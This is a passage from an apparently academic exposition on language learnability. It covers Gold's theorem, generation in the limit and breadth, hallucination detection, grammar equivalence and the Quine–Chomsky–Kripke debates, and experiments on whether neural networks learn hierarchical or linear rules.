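Johnson also criticises some of the replies to the theorem. One reply is that children hear sentences with a meaning and in a context, whereas Gold's learner gets bare strings. Johnson answers that a "string" may include symbols that describe its meaning and context, and that the proof still works for any class of these enriched languages that has the troublesome arrangement. That is correct, but the results on annotations show that enrichment can remove the arrangement. Every string in the nested language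 is also in the equal-count language, but this stops being true once strings carry their colours, because `()` with the colours 2, 2, 2 belongs only to the nested language. Meaning and context would help a child in the same way if the sentences shared by the true language and a larger rival differed in meaning or context between the two.

### The nativist reply

A nativist can accept all of this and point out that a conclusion can be true even if one proof of it fails. Real children face a harder task than Gold's learner in one respect, because their time is limited. They hear different sentences and receive different amounts of correction, but end up with very similar grammars after a few million examples. Infinitely many grammars fit any finite sample, so children must share some bias that leads them to generalise in the same way. If Marcus is right that feedback is too weak, they also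 need an internal mechanism for abandoning their errors.

This reply shows that children have biases, which few empiricists deny. The dispute is about what those biases are. MacWhinney lists several alternatives to an innate universal grammar, including reluctance to generalise, learning constructions item by item, and competition between forms. Through competition, hearing "went" repeatedly could gradually displace "goed" without anyone telling the child that "goed" is wrong.

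The nativist's better option is to argue from particular constructions. Chater defends learning from positive data, but accepts that children may know specific things for which they have had too little evidence. He estimates that they hear enough to learn agreement between nouns and verbs. The rule might take tens or hundreds of bits to state, but it saves roughly one bit per sentence, and a three-year-old has heard millions of sentences. The restriction on "wanna" is a much better candidate for the nativist, because learning it would take an estimated 3,800 years.

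A nativist who uses "wanna" as evidence would have to show that speakers reliably know the restriction and that it doesn't follow from a broader rule that can be learned from more common sentences. Evidence that children master the restriction early would strengthen the case. It would be weaker if adults were found to correct children's errors with it. Chater warns that researchers usually know too little about what children hear and what they learn from it to settle such cases.

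## Can a learner produce correct new strings without knowing the language?

A child or a language model needs to produce new grammatical sentences in English without having to identify its grammar. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, ask when positive examples are enough for this easier task.

As in Gold's setting, the target is on a list of candidate languages C₁, C₂, C₃, … and the learner reads a text for the target. After each example, the learner outputs a string instead of a grammar, and nobody tells it whether the string is correct. The learner generates in the limit if, after finitely many examples, every string it outputs belongs to the target and has not yet appeared in the text. The candidates must all be infinite, because a learner would eventually run out of new strings from a finite language.

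Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every such list and every text. The theorem covers the infinite regular languages and the infinite context-free languages, although no learner can identify either class from text.

The list is essential. If the target could be any infinite set of strings, an adversary could defeat every learner by never presenting a string the learner had already output. The strings it presented would form an infinite language containing none of the learner's new strings. This strategy fails when the target must be on a list, because the resulting language may not be on it. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) studies classes of languages too large to list, and proves that whenever generation is possible, a learner can generate while ignoring the order and repetition of the examples.

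### Correct under both rules

Generating correct new strings is easy for the two bracket languages. Every nested string also satisfies the equal-count rule, so a learner can output the shortest of `()`, `()()`, `()()()` and so on that has not yet appeared. Its output is correct from the first step under either rule. The learner uses the examples only to avoid repetition, so its output cannot show which language the examples come from.

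The same strings, such as `()()()`, belong to every language in the class that contains the nested language and its restrictions to a depth of at most 1, 2, 3 and so on. A learner can therefore produce correct strings without knowing which of these languages it is seeing, even though no learner can identify this class from text.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any finite list of candidate languages, a learner can generate correct new strings after seeing some number of different examples, fixed in advance. If two candidates have exactly ten strings in common, for instance, 11 different examples rule one of them out. If they have infinitely many in common, the learner can generate those and needs no examples. There is no such bound for identifying the language, even for the two bracket languages.

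### Critical languages

When the list of candidate languages is infinite, there may be no new string that is certain to be correct. In one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's examples, a candidate is any endless sequence of evenly spaced whole numbers, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, plus any finite set of extra numbers. The examples seen so far might all be extras, so no other number belongs to every candidate that fits them, and any new number the learner outputs might be wrong. If the learner generates from the first candidate that fits, it may be stuck forever with one that contains the whole target plus incorrect numbers.

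The solution is to look for critical languages. A candidate is critical if it contains every example so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them all. After t examples, the learner considers only C₁ to Cₜ, takes the last critical language among them, and outputs a new string from it.

Suppose the list begins with the equal-count language and the nested language, followed by versions of the nested language with a maximum depth of 1, 2, 3 and so on. The table shows which language the learner uses after each of six examples.

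| Step | New example | Last critical language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `()` | equal-count |
| 2 | `()()` | nested |
| 3 | `()()()` | depth at most 1 |
| 4 | `(())` | depth at most 2 |
| 5 | `((()))` | depth at most 3 |
| 6 | `)(` | equal-count |

At step 1 the learner may output `)(`, which would be a mistake if the target were the nested language. From step 2 to step 5 it outputs only nested strings. At step 6 the new example rules out every language except the equal-count one. If the sixth example and all later ones had been nested to a depth of at most 3, the learner would have stayed with the language of strings nested to that depth. If the target were the full nested language, the learner would keep changing languages as deeper strings appeared, but every string it output after step 1 would be correct.

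To prove that this works for every list, let the target be C_z. Any earlier candidate that lacks a string of the target drops out when that string appears in the text. Once all of these have dropped out, the remaining earlier candidates all contain the target, so the target is critical from then on. Each critical language is contained in every critical language before it on the list. So once the target is critical and the learner considers at least z candidates, the last critical language it considers is either the target or a subset of it. Every string in that language belongs to the target, so the learner can produce correct strings without knowing which candidate is the target.

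For some classes of languages, such as the context-free languages, no algorithm can always decide whether one language contains another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by comparing candidates only on the first m strings over the alphabet, and raising m until the last critical language contains a new string among them. The comparison may not hold for later strings, but the output is always one of the m strings compared. The algorithm therefore only has to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate.

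Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, have since verified the theorem in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Their library covers 30 papers in this field and catalogues 405 claims, 14 of which are inconsistent or contradicted as stated.

An adversary can make Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm take arbitrarily long to become correct. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives an algorithm that becomes correct after a number of distinct examples that depends on the target language and the list of candidates, but not on the order of the examples. The algorithm goes through the candidates that fit the examples, intersecting them one at a time and skipping any that would make the intersection finite. This requires a way to tell whether an intersection is infinite. Charikar and Pabbaraju prove that no algorithm can give the same guarantee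 if it can only check whether individual strings belong to each candidate, even when the list contains just two languages.

### The price is breadth

A learner that outputs only repetitions of `()`, such as `()()()`, makes no mistakes, but it produces only one string of each even length. At length 40, that is one of more than 6.5 billion correctly nested strings.

The general algorithm can be almost as narrow. Let C₁ be A, the language of all strings of a's. For each n ≥ 2, let Cₙ contain all strings of up to n a's, plus all longer strings whose length is a power of two. Suppose the target is A and the text presents `a`, `aa`, `aaa` and so on in order. After t examples, Cₜ is the last critical language, and all its unseen strings have power-of-two lengths. If the learner always outputs the shortest new string, it produces only 19 of the first million strings in A.

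To find out whether a learner can avoid this, we can stop the text after n examples and collect every string the learner could then generate. In *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) say that the learner has exact breadth if these are exactly the target's unseen strings. They prove that a learner can eventually achieve exact breadth on every text if and only if each candidate language has a tell-tale set, which is Angluin's condition for identification. The strings such a learner can generate, together with the examples, make up the whole target, so achieving exact breadth is as hard as identifying the language.

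Approximate breadth, which allows the learner to miss finitely many strings, is sometimes easier to achieve. One example is the class containing the set of all whole numbers and every set that lacks exactly one of them. No learner can identify this class with a single guess. But after n examples, the learner can offer every number above n or below −n. Once n is large enough, the learner no longer offers any missing number, and it omits only finitely many correct ones.

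Charikar and Pabbaraju define a similar goal, exhaustive generation. The learner may make finitely many errors after the text stops, and strings it has already seen or output count towards its coverage. For the same class, a learner can output 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, whatever the examples, and make at most one mistake.

Both goals are attainable under the same condition, a weaker form of Angluin's. Each language must have a finite set of strings such that any candidate language that contains them and is a proper subset of it lacks only finitely many of its strings. The regular languages do not meet even this condition. The class of nested languages with different depth limits also fails, because any finite set of nested strings fits within some depth limit, and that limit excludes infinitely many other nested strings.

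Charikar and Pabbaraju's impossibility proof uses sets of integers, but it also works for brackets, with an adversary that proceeds in stages like Gold's. The adversary moves to the next depth once the learner would generate at most finitely many strings deeper than the current one. This produces a text for the full nested language on which the learner repeatedly leaves out infinitely many correct strings. A learner that instead kept generating infinitely many strings at untested depths would generate wrong strings whenever the language had a depth limit.

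The number example also depends on a learner whose set of possible outputs never stops changing, since the range it excludes keeps growing. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if this set must eventually stop changing, approximate breadth requires the full form of Angluin's condition as well. This matters for language models because developers normally stop training and release a fixed model.

### How much can a learner cover?

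These definitions do not distinguish a learner that misses half the language from one that misses nearly all of it. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) introduced a finer measure. The target's strings are listed in a fixed order, such as by length, and the measure uses the share of the first N strings that the learner ever outputs. The lower density is the smallest value that this share keeps coming arbitrarily close to as N grows. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has a lower density of zero in the power-of-two example, but Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm whose lower density is always at least 1/8.

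*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised the share of the target language's strings that a learner can be guaranteed to produce to 1/2. Even a learner that knows the target language cannot guarantee more, because the adversary can go through an ordered list of its strings and present every other one before the learner produces it.

The improved algorithms still guess too narrowly at times. In the power-of-two example, a learner can guess A for one step whenever an example refutes its current sparse guess. If the target is sparse, the refutations eventually stop, and so do the wrong guesses. If the target is A, the learner returns to A infinitely often but can never stay there. Kleinberg and Wei prove that a learner that must name a candidate inside the target at each step sometimes cannot avoid this oscillation.

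The second paper also drops the requirement that the text include every string of the target. If the strings in the text have lower density α in the target, the learner can still generate correctly, and its output will have lower density at least α/2 in the target. This is closer to practice, since any real corpus omits most of its language, but the text must still be infinite.

A learner may do well on this measure and still skip runs of 10, 100 and 1,000 consecutive strings, if the runs come so late in the order that they barely affect the overall share. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure coverage within every sufficiently long run. They show that the best achievable coverage by this standard can be any value from 0 to 1/2, depending on the list and the target. If strings are points in a space of two or more dimensions,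 like the vectors that language models use to represent text, there may be no best learner, because covering one possible target as well as possible can mean covering another less well.

### Wrong examples, short memories and endless errors

A learner can still generate correct new strings if the text contains finitely many wrong examples. For every candidate language and every finite set of strings, we can add their union to the list of candidates. The longer list is still countable, and a text with finitely many errors is a correct text for one of the added languages. The learner therefore eventually outputs only new strings of that language. Once all the wrong strings have appeared in the text, every new string the learner outputs belongs to the target. However, Kleinberg and Wei cite a proof by Bai and colleagues that finitely many wrong examples can make full coverage impossible.

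Limited memory can matter even with three candidate languages if the learner must name one rather than only output strings. Li and Zhang describe an example from *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026) in which all three languages contain an infinite set T. One also contains a and b, another a and c, and the last b and c. A learner can output strings from T without identifying the target, but to name a candidate inside the target, it must name the target itself while remembering only its previous guess.

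Suppose the learner's guess after an example from T is the language with a and b. The next example is either a or b. Both fit, so the learner keeps its guess. Then c appears. The target must contain c and whichever of a and b came before, but the learner has no record of which it was. If the text never repeats the earlier letter, the learner's guess will stay wrong forever in one of the two possible histories.

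Li and Zhang show that a learner with unlimited memory fails on the same three languages if its own earlier outputs can reappear among the examples. After it has guessed the language with a and b, either letter in the data might be its own output, so the same dilemma arises when c appears. Developers who train models on text from the web have a version of this problem, since some of that text came from earlier models.

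Success can also be defined without requiring errors to stop. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) defines it by precision, the share of the learner's outputs that are correct, and recall, the share of the target that the learner covers. Suppose a learner of the depth-limited bracket languages usually stays within the depth it has seen, but tries a deeper string at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. If there is a depth limit, the learner may go on making errors forever, but only 1,000 of its first million outputs are such attempts, and their share tends to zero. For many purposes, this is better than never trying anything new.

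### Detecting false outputs

Another program might be able to detect whether a model can produce wrong strings. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) give a detector a text for the target and let it check whether the model can produce any given string. After each example, the detector outputs a verdict on whether everything the model can produce belongs to the target. It succeeds if its verdicts are all correct from some point on.

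Karbasi and colleagues prove that such a detector exists for a countable class if and only if the class is identifiable from text. Given an identification algorithm, a detector is easy to build. After t examples, it checks whether the model can produce any of the first t strings over the alphabet that the algorithm's guessed language excludes. Once the guess is right, the detector will eventually find an incorrect string if the model can produce one.

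For the other direction, suppose we have a detector and want to identify the target. We treat each candidate as a model's output and use the detector to check it for false strings. Our guess is the first candidate that contains all the examples and passes this check. The examples eventually rule out any candidate that lacks part of the target, and the detector eventually rejects any that has extra strings, because those strings are false.

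For every countable class of languages, a detector given labelled negative examples can eventually determine whether a model produces strings outside the language. It reports no problem until it sees a string labelled "out" that the model can produce. Every string outside the language eventually appears with its label, so the detector catches every faulty model. Later examples can overturn only a report of no problem. *On the Limits of Language Generation* similarly shows that negative examples make generation with breadth possible for every countable class.

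Karbasi and colleagues take their result as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The result does not show that a realistic amount of feedback is enough, and they leave open how many negative examples a detector needs.

The impossibility result also concerns judging everything a model could ever produce. To judge a single string, a detector can call it false until it appears in the text, and it will be correct in the limit for any class. This method is useless in practice because it rejects every correct new sentence, but it shows how little a guarantee in the limit can mean. An all-or-nothing verdict is also awkward for real language models, because softmax gives every string some probability. Without a cut-off, nearly all models would count as faulty.

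### What fluent output establishes

Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that their theorem shows generation to be tractable without any statistical regularities in the examples. This is right in principle, but it does not explain how language models succeed. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm works through a list of candidates that is certain to include the target, and nothing suggests that training a neural network does anything similar. Training also penalises a model heavily for leaving out common correct strings, so the results on breadth are closer to a language model's task than the original theorem is.

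The theorem also sets no limit on how many examples a learner may need before its errors stop. *On the Limits of Language Generation* proves a stronger result for randomly sampled examples. For every countable class of languages, some learner's probability of being able to generate a wrong or already seen string falls exponentially with the number of examples. But the rate depends on the unknown distribution, so a user can't calculate how many examples are enough.

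Despite these gaps, the theorem shows that a system can produce endless correct new strings without having worked out the rules behind them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm does this, and on some texts it never settles on any language. Kalavasis and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose we want a learner whose output scores strictly better for the target than for every other candidate, on any measure we choose, such as how well it predicts the language's strings. This is achievable only if every candidate has a tell-tale set. Correctness alone is not such a measure, because nested strings are all correct in the equal-count language too.

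Prompts make the learner's task harder, since it must complete a beginning that someone else has chosen. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to this case, provided that every candidate on the list allows arbitrarily long completions of every prompt. For the two bracket languages, `((` is a permitted prompt, and a learner that completes it to form nested strings is again correct under both rules. Only an equal-count learner could correctly complete a single closing bracket, but that prompt is not permitted because no nested string begins with one.

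## Does the set of accepted strings settle which grammar a learner uses?

Suppose an observer somehow knew every string that a learner accepts. That would settle the learner's language, but it would leave the grammar open. Here are two grammars with a single placeholder, S:

- S may become `aS` or `a`.
- S may become `Sa` or `a`.

Both grammars generate `a`, `aa`, `aaa` and so on. The first makes `aaa` by putting an `a` before the unit `aa`, which gives the structure [a [a [a]]]. The second puts the `a` after `aa`, which gives [[[a] a] a]. Linguists draw such structures as trees, and these two trees branch in opposite directions.

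Two grammars are weakly equivalent if they generate the same strings, and strongly equivalent if they also give those strings the same trees. The difference matters whenever the meaning of a string depends on how its parts combine. For example, `9 − 4 − 2` equals 3 if the first two numbers form a unit, and 7 if the last two do.

Knowing how often each string occurs would not help tell the two grammars apart. If each grammar's two rules are equally likely to be used at each step, both grammars produce a string of n a's with probability 1/2^n.

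### The smallest automaton for a regular language

For a regular language, the set of accepted strings determines a unique smallest deterministic finite automaton, apart from the names of its states. Two beginnings are equivalent if exactly the same continuations turn them into strings of the language. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, states that a language is regular if and only if its beginnings fall into finitely many groups of equivalent ones. The number of groups is the number of states in the smallest automaton.

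Suppose the accepted strings are the strings of 0s and 1s that contain an odd number of 1s. A beginning with an even number of 1s is completed only by continuations with an odd number of 1s, and a beginning with an odd number only by continuations with an even number. Beginnings therefore fall into two groups, according to which continuations complete them.

An automaton needs at least two states for this language. The empty string and `1` cannot lead to the same state, because the machine must reject the first and accept the second. In a two-state machine, all the "even" beginnings must lead to one state and all the "odd" ones to the other. The machine must therefore start in "even", accept in "odd", change state when it reads a 1 and stay in the same state when it reads a 0.

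Larger machines can accept the same strings. One with four states could track the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by 4, and accept if the remainder is 1 or 3. So even for a regular language, the set of accepted strings determines the smallest automaton but not necessarily the one a particular learner uses. The theorem is still useful, and some tests of trained models rely on it.

### Why context-free grammars are harder

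Choosing the smallest grammar does not work for context-free grammars. The two grammars for strings of a's are equally small, and there is no reason to prefer either.

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they are weakly equivalent. A program can check all strings in order until it finds a string that only one grammar generates, but if the grammars are weakly equivalent, the search never ends.

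This rules out any general procedure for converting each context-free grammar to a standard grammar for its language, the same one for all equivalent grammars. If a program could do this, we could decide whether two grammars are equivalent by converting both and testing whether the results are isomorphic, meaning identical apart from the names of their placeholders. Clark (2013) points out in *Learning Trees from Strings* that a program can test for isomorphism by trying every way of matching the placeholders.

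### Learning trees from strings

Clark asks when a learner that sees only strings can find the right trees. In what he calls strong learning, the learner must settle on a grammar isomorphic to the target grammar. If the candidates include two non-isomorphic grammars for the same language, no learner can succeed on both, because every text for one is also a text for the other. An informant would not help, because both grammars accept and reject the same strings.

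Strong learning therefore requires a class with only one grammar for each language. Clark defines a standard grammar for languages that meet two conditions. First, the language must be substitutable, as it must be for Clark and Eyraud's learner. This means that if two pieces share one context, they share all their contexts.

Clark's second condition is that a language must have finitely many prime groups of interchangeable pieces. In the language a^n c b^n, the pieces `c`, `acb` and `aacbb` belong to one group, while `a` and `aa` each form a group of their own. The group of `aa` is composite, because its members are exactly the strings made by joining two members of the group of `a`. A group that does not split into two others in this way is prime. The group of `c` is prime, because a single symbol cannot be divided into two non-empty pieces. This language has infinitely many groups, but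 only those of `a`, `b` and `c` are prime, so it meets the condition.

The standard grammar has a start symbol and one placeholder for each prime group. For a^n c b^n, A becomes `a`, B becomes `b`, and C becomes either `c` or ACB. The grammar leaves out the rule that turns C into AACBB, because the ACB in the middle is already a C.

Clark and Eyraud's learner can settle on different grammars for this language, depending on the examples. Given `acb` and `aacbb`, it settles on a larger grammar than it does given `c` and `acb`, and the larger grammar allows every possible two-way branching of `aacbb`. Clark's new algorithm uses the earlier learner's grammar to check which pieces are interchangeable, finds the prime groups and then builds the standard grammar. He proves that it settles on the same grammar whatever the order of the examples, and that its running time is polynomial in the size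 of the data.

The equal-count language meets both conditions. Its standard grammar gives five trees to `()()`, three to `())(` and two to `(())`. The nested language is not substitutable, so the method provides no standard grammar for it.

In these results, the "right trees" are those of a standard grammar that Clark defines for each language. One of his own examples shows how they can differ from the trees a writer had in mind. Textbooks build the logical formula (A ∨ B), "A or B", by joining two formulas with a connective. Clark's standard grammar treats "A ∨" as a unit, because it can appear in the same place as the symbol for "not". He notes that the resulting trees are still suitable for interpreting the formulas. But if the person who wrote the formulas had the textbook grammar in mind, the algorithm would learn all the right strings and give them different trees from the writer's.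 The strings determine the standard grammar only by Clark's definition, which is not evidence about what any speaker or network does.

Clark's later paper *Canonical Context-Free Grammars and Strong Learning* extends the method to languages that are not substitutable, and Clark (2021) gives an efficient strong learner for a class of probabilistic grammars. These learners also depend on conditions that exclude rival grammars in advance.

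### Quine's schoolboys and Chomsky's reply

If English speakers cannot state their grammar, and several grammars generate the same sentences, is there a fact about which one they use? In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), the philosopher Quine imagined two schools in Denmark that teach English with different systems of rules. Both systems generate exactly the same sentences, and the boys from the two schools end up sounding alike.

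Quine argues that both systems fit every boy's speech, because both describe it accurately, but each guides only the boys who learned it. In his sense, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Both systems also fit the speech of native speakers but don't guide it, because native speakers never learned either one.

Chomsky and his followers claimed that native speakers unconsciously follow one grammar and not another that accepts the same strings. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could support it. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Speakers accept the sentence either way. Asking them which division is the real one doesn't help, because the linguist does not yet know what the question means. Quine suggested looking at which transformations or inferences speakers accept.

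English speakers can turn "Ann read the book" into "What Ann did was read the book", which keeps "read the book" together. This favours a grammar in which those three words form a unit, but only if we assume that speakers' rules move whole units. A complicated enough grammar could divide the first sentence differently and still relate it to the second.

In *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, a 1986 lecture, Chomsky replied that Quine had started from the wrong object, a set of sentences considered apart from any speaker. Chomsky calls such a set an "E-language", and the system in a speaker's mind or brain an "I-language". Something in the brain distinguishes speakers of English from speakers of Japanese, and he argues that identifying it is an ordinary scientific problem. A grammar could therefore generate all the right sentences and still be wrong about the speaker's I-language.

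He also doubts that the set of English sentences is well defined. "The child seems sleeping" is not well formed, yet English speakers give it a definite meaning. Quine partly agreed, observing that linguists have no behavioural test for exactly which strings are well formed, and so round off their data. For a human language, then, it may not make sense even to suppose that an observer knows every accepted string. That assumption is safer for an artificial learner that labels each string true or false.

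Chomsky is right that two speakers could accept the same sentences and differ in how their brains produce them, but this does not show that a given speaker's brain matches either of two proposed grammars. The philosopher Michael Devitt, whom Slezak (2007) quotes and criticises, calls the thesis that speakers mentally represent linguistic rules "implausible and unsupported". Settling the dispute requires evidence, which Chomsky (2007), in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, would accept from any source, including how children acquire language and how brain damage impairs it.

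### Causes and breakdowns

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans explained how such evidence could distinguish between equivalent systems. His example is a language of 100 sentences, each made from one of ten names and one of ten predicates. Two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, but one lists the meaning of each sentence separately, while the other lists the meanings of the 20 words and adds a rule for combining them.

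The two theories differ as accounts of what happens inside a speaker. If the word-by-word theory is right, one internal state helps to explain the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences that contain the name "John". Damage to that state should affect all ten sentences together, and a speaker who learns a new name from one or two sentences should understand it with the other predicates. If the speaker has 100 separate states, the speaker can lose or learn each sentence alone. Wright (1986) describes this view as requiring the form of a theory of meaning to reflect the causal structure of the physical states behind the speaker's dispositions.

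Martin Davies developed the proposal in 1987 and considered a third theory, which has no separate rule for combining words because each predicate's entry specifies what it means with any name. Losing a single word would look the same under the second and third theories, but changing how words combine would not. If there is one shared rule, revising it affects all 100 sentences, whereas revising one predicate's entry affects only ten.

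A state of this kind may not be knowledge in the ordinary sense, and *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) accepts that it is not a genuine belief. The paper still defends Davies's requirement that the structure of the theory should mirror the causal structure in the speaker. A theory that meets this requirement seems enough for an observer who wants to know how a learner works. The requirement also supplies the criterion Quine demanded, at least where two grammars imply different causal structures. If they do not, there may be no further fact about which one the learner uses.

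Breakdowns could distinguish two procedures for the nested rule in the same way. One keeps a count of open brackets. The other repeatedly deletes a neighbouring pair `()` and accepts if nothing is left. Both accept exactly the nested strings. Suppose a fault prevents the first from counting above five and stops the second after five deletions. The first still accepts `()()()()()()`, where the count never exceeds one, but the second fails because the string has six pairs. With neural networks, researchers can cause such breakdowns by changing internal activations.

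### Kripke's problem

Nobody ever sees all the strings a learner would accept. In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke used this limitation to question whether people follow rules at all. In his example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 answers "125" to 68 + 57. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a function that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the person's past answers fit both functions.

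A similar rival to the nested rule would match that rule for strings of up to 1,000 symbols and the equal-count rule for longer ones. No test on strings within that limit could tell the two rules apart. Kripke's sceptic goes further and claims there is nothing to discover, because no fact about the person's past behaviour or mental history makes it true that they meant addition.

A common reply is that the person was disposed to answer "125" before anyone asked. Quine defended such dispositions by comparing them with solubility, a substance's disposition to dissolve if put in water. On this view, a learner's rule depends on what it would do with strings that nobody has given it.

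Kripke objected that people's dispositions are finite too, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. He also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes, so a rule read directly from their dispositions would count their regular mistakes as correct. Defenders can reply that the relevant disposition is what the person would do with unlimited time and memory and no slips. Kripke answered that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would do, and that excluding slips assumes we already know which rule the person is following.

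### Describing a finite learner with an infinite grammar

Every physical learner has limited memory, so a finite automaton could match its behaviour exactly. Describing the learner with a grammar that allows unlimited nesting is therefore an idealisation that needs some justification.

Suppose a device counts open brackets in a register of three binary digits, which can hold the numbers from 0 to 7. It accepts exactly the strings nested to a depth of at most 7. The smallest automaton for this language has nine states, one for each count and one for failure. A second device stores that automaton as a table and looks up each move, so it accepts the same strings. If an engineer adds a fourth digit to the first device's register, the same program handles nesting to a depth of 15. Adding memory to the second device does not change which strings it accepts until someone writes new rows for its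 table.

This is a reason to describe the first device as following the unlimited nested rule with limited memory. The rule and the memory limit belong to different parts of the device, and either can be changed without changing the other. We can also use this description to predict what will happen when the limit changes, which we cannot do from a list of the strings accepted so far.

Economy is another, weaker reason. With two types of bracket, the device has to remember which type to close next, so the smallest automaton has 256 states for a depth of 7 and more than two million for a depth of 20. A short program with a stack describes both cases if we state the limit separately. But this description may only be convenient for the observer, since it would fit the accepted strings equally well if the device used a huge table.

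For people, pencil and paper can serve as the extra digit. If someone can work out a deeply nested sentence on paper but not in their head, without being taught any new grammar, limited memory plausibly explains the original failure. Chomsky gives a more extreme example, in which a man with Parkinson's disease loses the ability to speak and understand English, then regains it when he takes a drug. Since he recovers English and not Japanese, something must have survived while the ability was gone. The argument is conceptual, Chomsky says, and does not depend on the medical facts. It supports a distinction between knowledge and the ability to use it, but it does not show that what survived was an infinite grammar.

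The register doesn't refute Kripke's sceptic either. It shows what the device would do with more memory, but not whether its failure at depth 8 is a mistake or part of what it does. An observer who only wants to predict the device's behaviour can leave that question open. A trained neural network is a harder case because it may have no separate register to enlarge. To justify describing it with an infinite grammar, the observer would need evidence that the same procedure works at every depth the network can handle, and that it fails at greater depths because it lacks memory or numerical precision.

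## When the training data fit several rules, which one does a neural network learn?

Two networks can fit the same training examples perfectly and still treat new examples differently. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to generalise in one way rather than another. Researchers measure this bias by training networks on examples that fit two rules, then testing them on examples where the rules disagree.

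### Turning statements into questions

The best-known experiment of this kind uses English yes/no questions, which also feature in the argument for innate grammar. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, extended a version they had introduced in 2018. A network reads a statement and has to output the matching question. Two rules could do this:

- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary (a helping verb such as "do" or "don't") to the front.
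- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause to the front.

In training, "the newts do see my yak who does fly" becomes "do the newts see my yak who does fly?" Both rules give this question, because the first auxiliary is also the main one. The test uses statements like "your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The hierarchical rule, which moves the main auxiliary, gives "do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" The linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary, gives "don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

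The training data also include statements that the network only has to copy. Some of these, like the one about the zebras, have a clause in the middle, but no training example turns such a sentence into a question.

If we write each statement and its question as a single string, each rule defines a language. Neither language contains the other, unlike the nested and equal-count languages, so one example that pairs a sentence like the zebra one with its question would refute the wrong rule. A text in Gold's sense would eventually include such an example, but the experimenters leave them all out of the training data.

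McCoy and colleagues score only the first word of each answer, because the networks often made unrelated mistakes later in the sentence. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on the test statements, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%. However, because each statement has at most one relative clause, a network could also score 100% without working out the structure of the sentence, by moving the second auxiliary whenever "who" or "that" comes before the first.

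A second task, tense inflection, has the same design. The network puts a past-tense sentence into the present, so it must choose between "swims" and "swim" for "my zebra by the yaks swam". The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "zebra", and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". In the training sentences, both rules give the same verb.

### Architecture and objective

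McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of each type of network, each with a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The types included LSTMs and GRUs, two recurrent networks that engineers often treat as interchangeable. When both had the same mechanism for looking back at earlier words, the median GRU moved the main auxiliary in 78% of test statements, while the median LSTM did so in only 5%.

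This seems to be partly because a GRU keeps the numbers in its memory between −1 and 1. An LSTM's memory has no such limits, so it can act as a counter, which makes word positions easier to track. Imposing the limits on the LSTM raised its score to 43%, and removing them from the GRU lowered its score to 54%.

Other details mattered just as much. A different look-back mechanism cut the GRU's score from 78% to 17%, and one simpler type of network scored between 17% and 90% depending only on the random seed. Only networks that received the correct grammatical tree for each sentence, and combined its words in the order the tree specified, followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require built-in structure of this kind. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that transformers also strongly favoured the linear rule.

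These studies trained networks only to predict the output from the input. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared this objective with four others, including language modelling, in which the network learns to predict every word of both the statement and the question. Only language modelling gave high scores on all five tasks. On English questions, small transformers trained this way averaged about 75% over five seeds. GRUs also learned the hierarchical rule with this objective, but not when trained to predict only the question.

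The transformers reached perfect accuracy on sentences like those in training long before their test scores rose. Murty and colleagues had described this delay in 2023 and named it structural grokking. A researcher who stopped training once the networks mastered the training task could have concluded that transformers learn the linear rule.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language modelling helps because a grammar built from phrases is a simpler account of whole sentences, even if the linear rule is simpler for questions alone. They tested this on subject–verb agreement with a calculation like Horning's, which weighs a grammar's simplicity against its fit to the data. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically where a hierarchical grammar scored better than a linear one, but not in a case where the linear grammar scored better. This is a correlation over a few datasets, so it does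 not show that training compares grammars this way.

A single network can also contain both rules. Partway through training, one transformer scored 30% on the test statements. Ahuja and colleagues switched off some of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, without changing its weights. One set of remaining heads scored 100%, and another scored 0% but still answered the ordinary questions perfectly. The same procedure found neither rule in untrained networks, so selecting heads did not by itself create the rules. When the researchers added 10,000 training examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the linear rule.

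### The sentences that decide between the rules

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the architecture, objective and question examples fixed, and changed only the statements to be copied. They trained transformers on each version of the data, using 50 random seeds. Every network reached 100% accuracy on questions like those in training.

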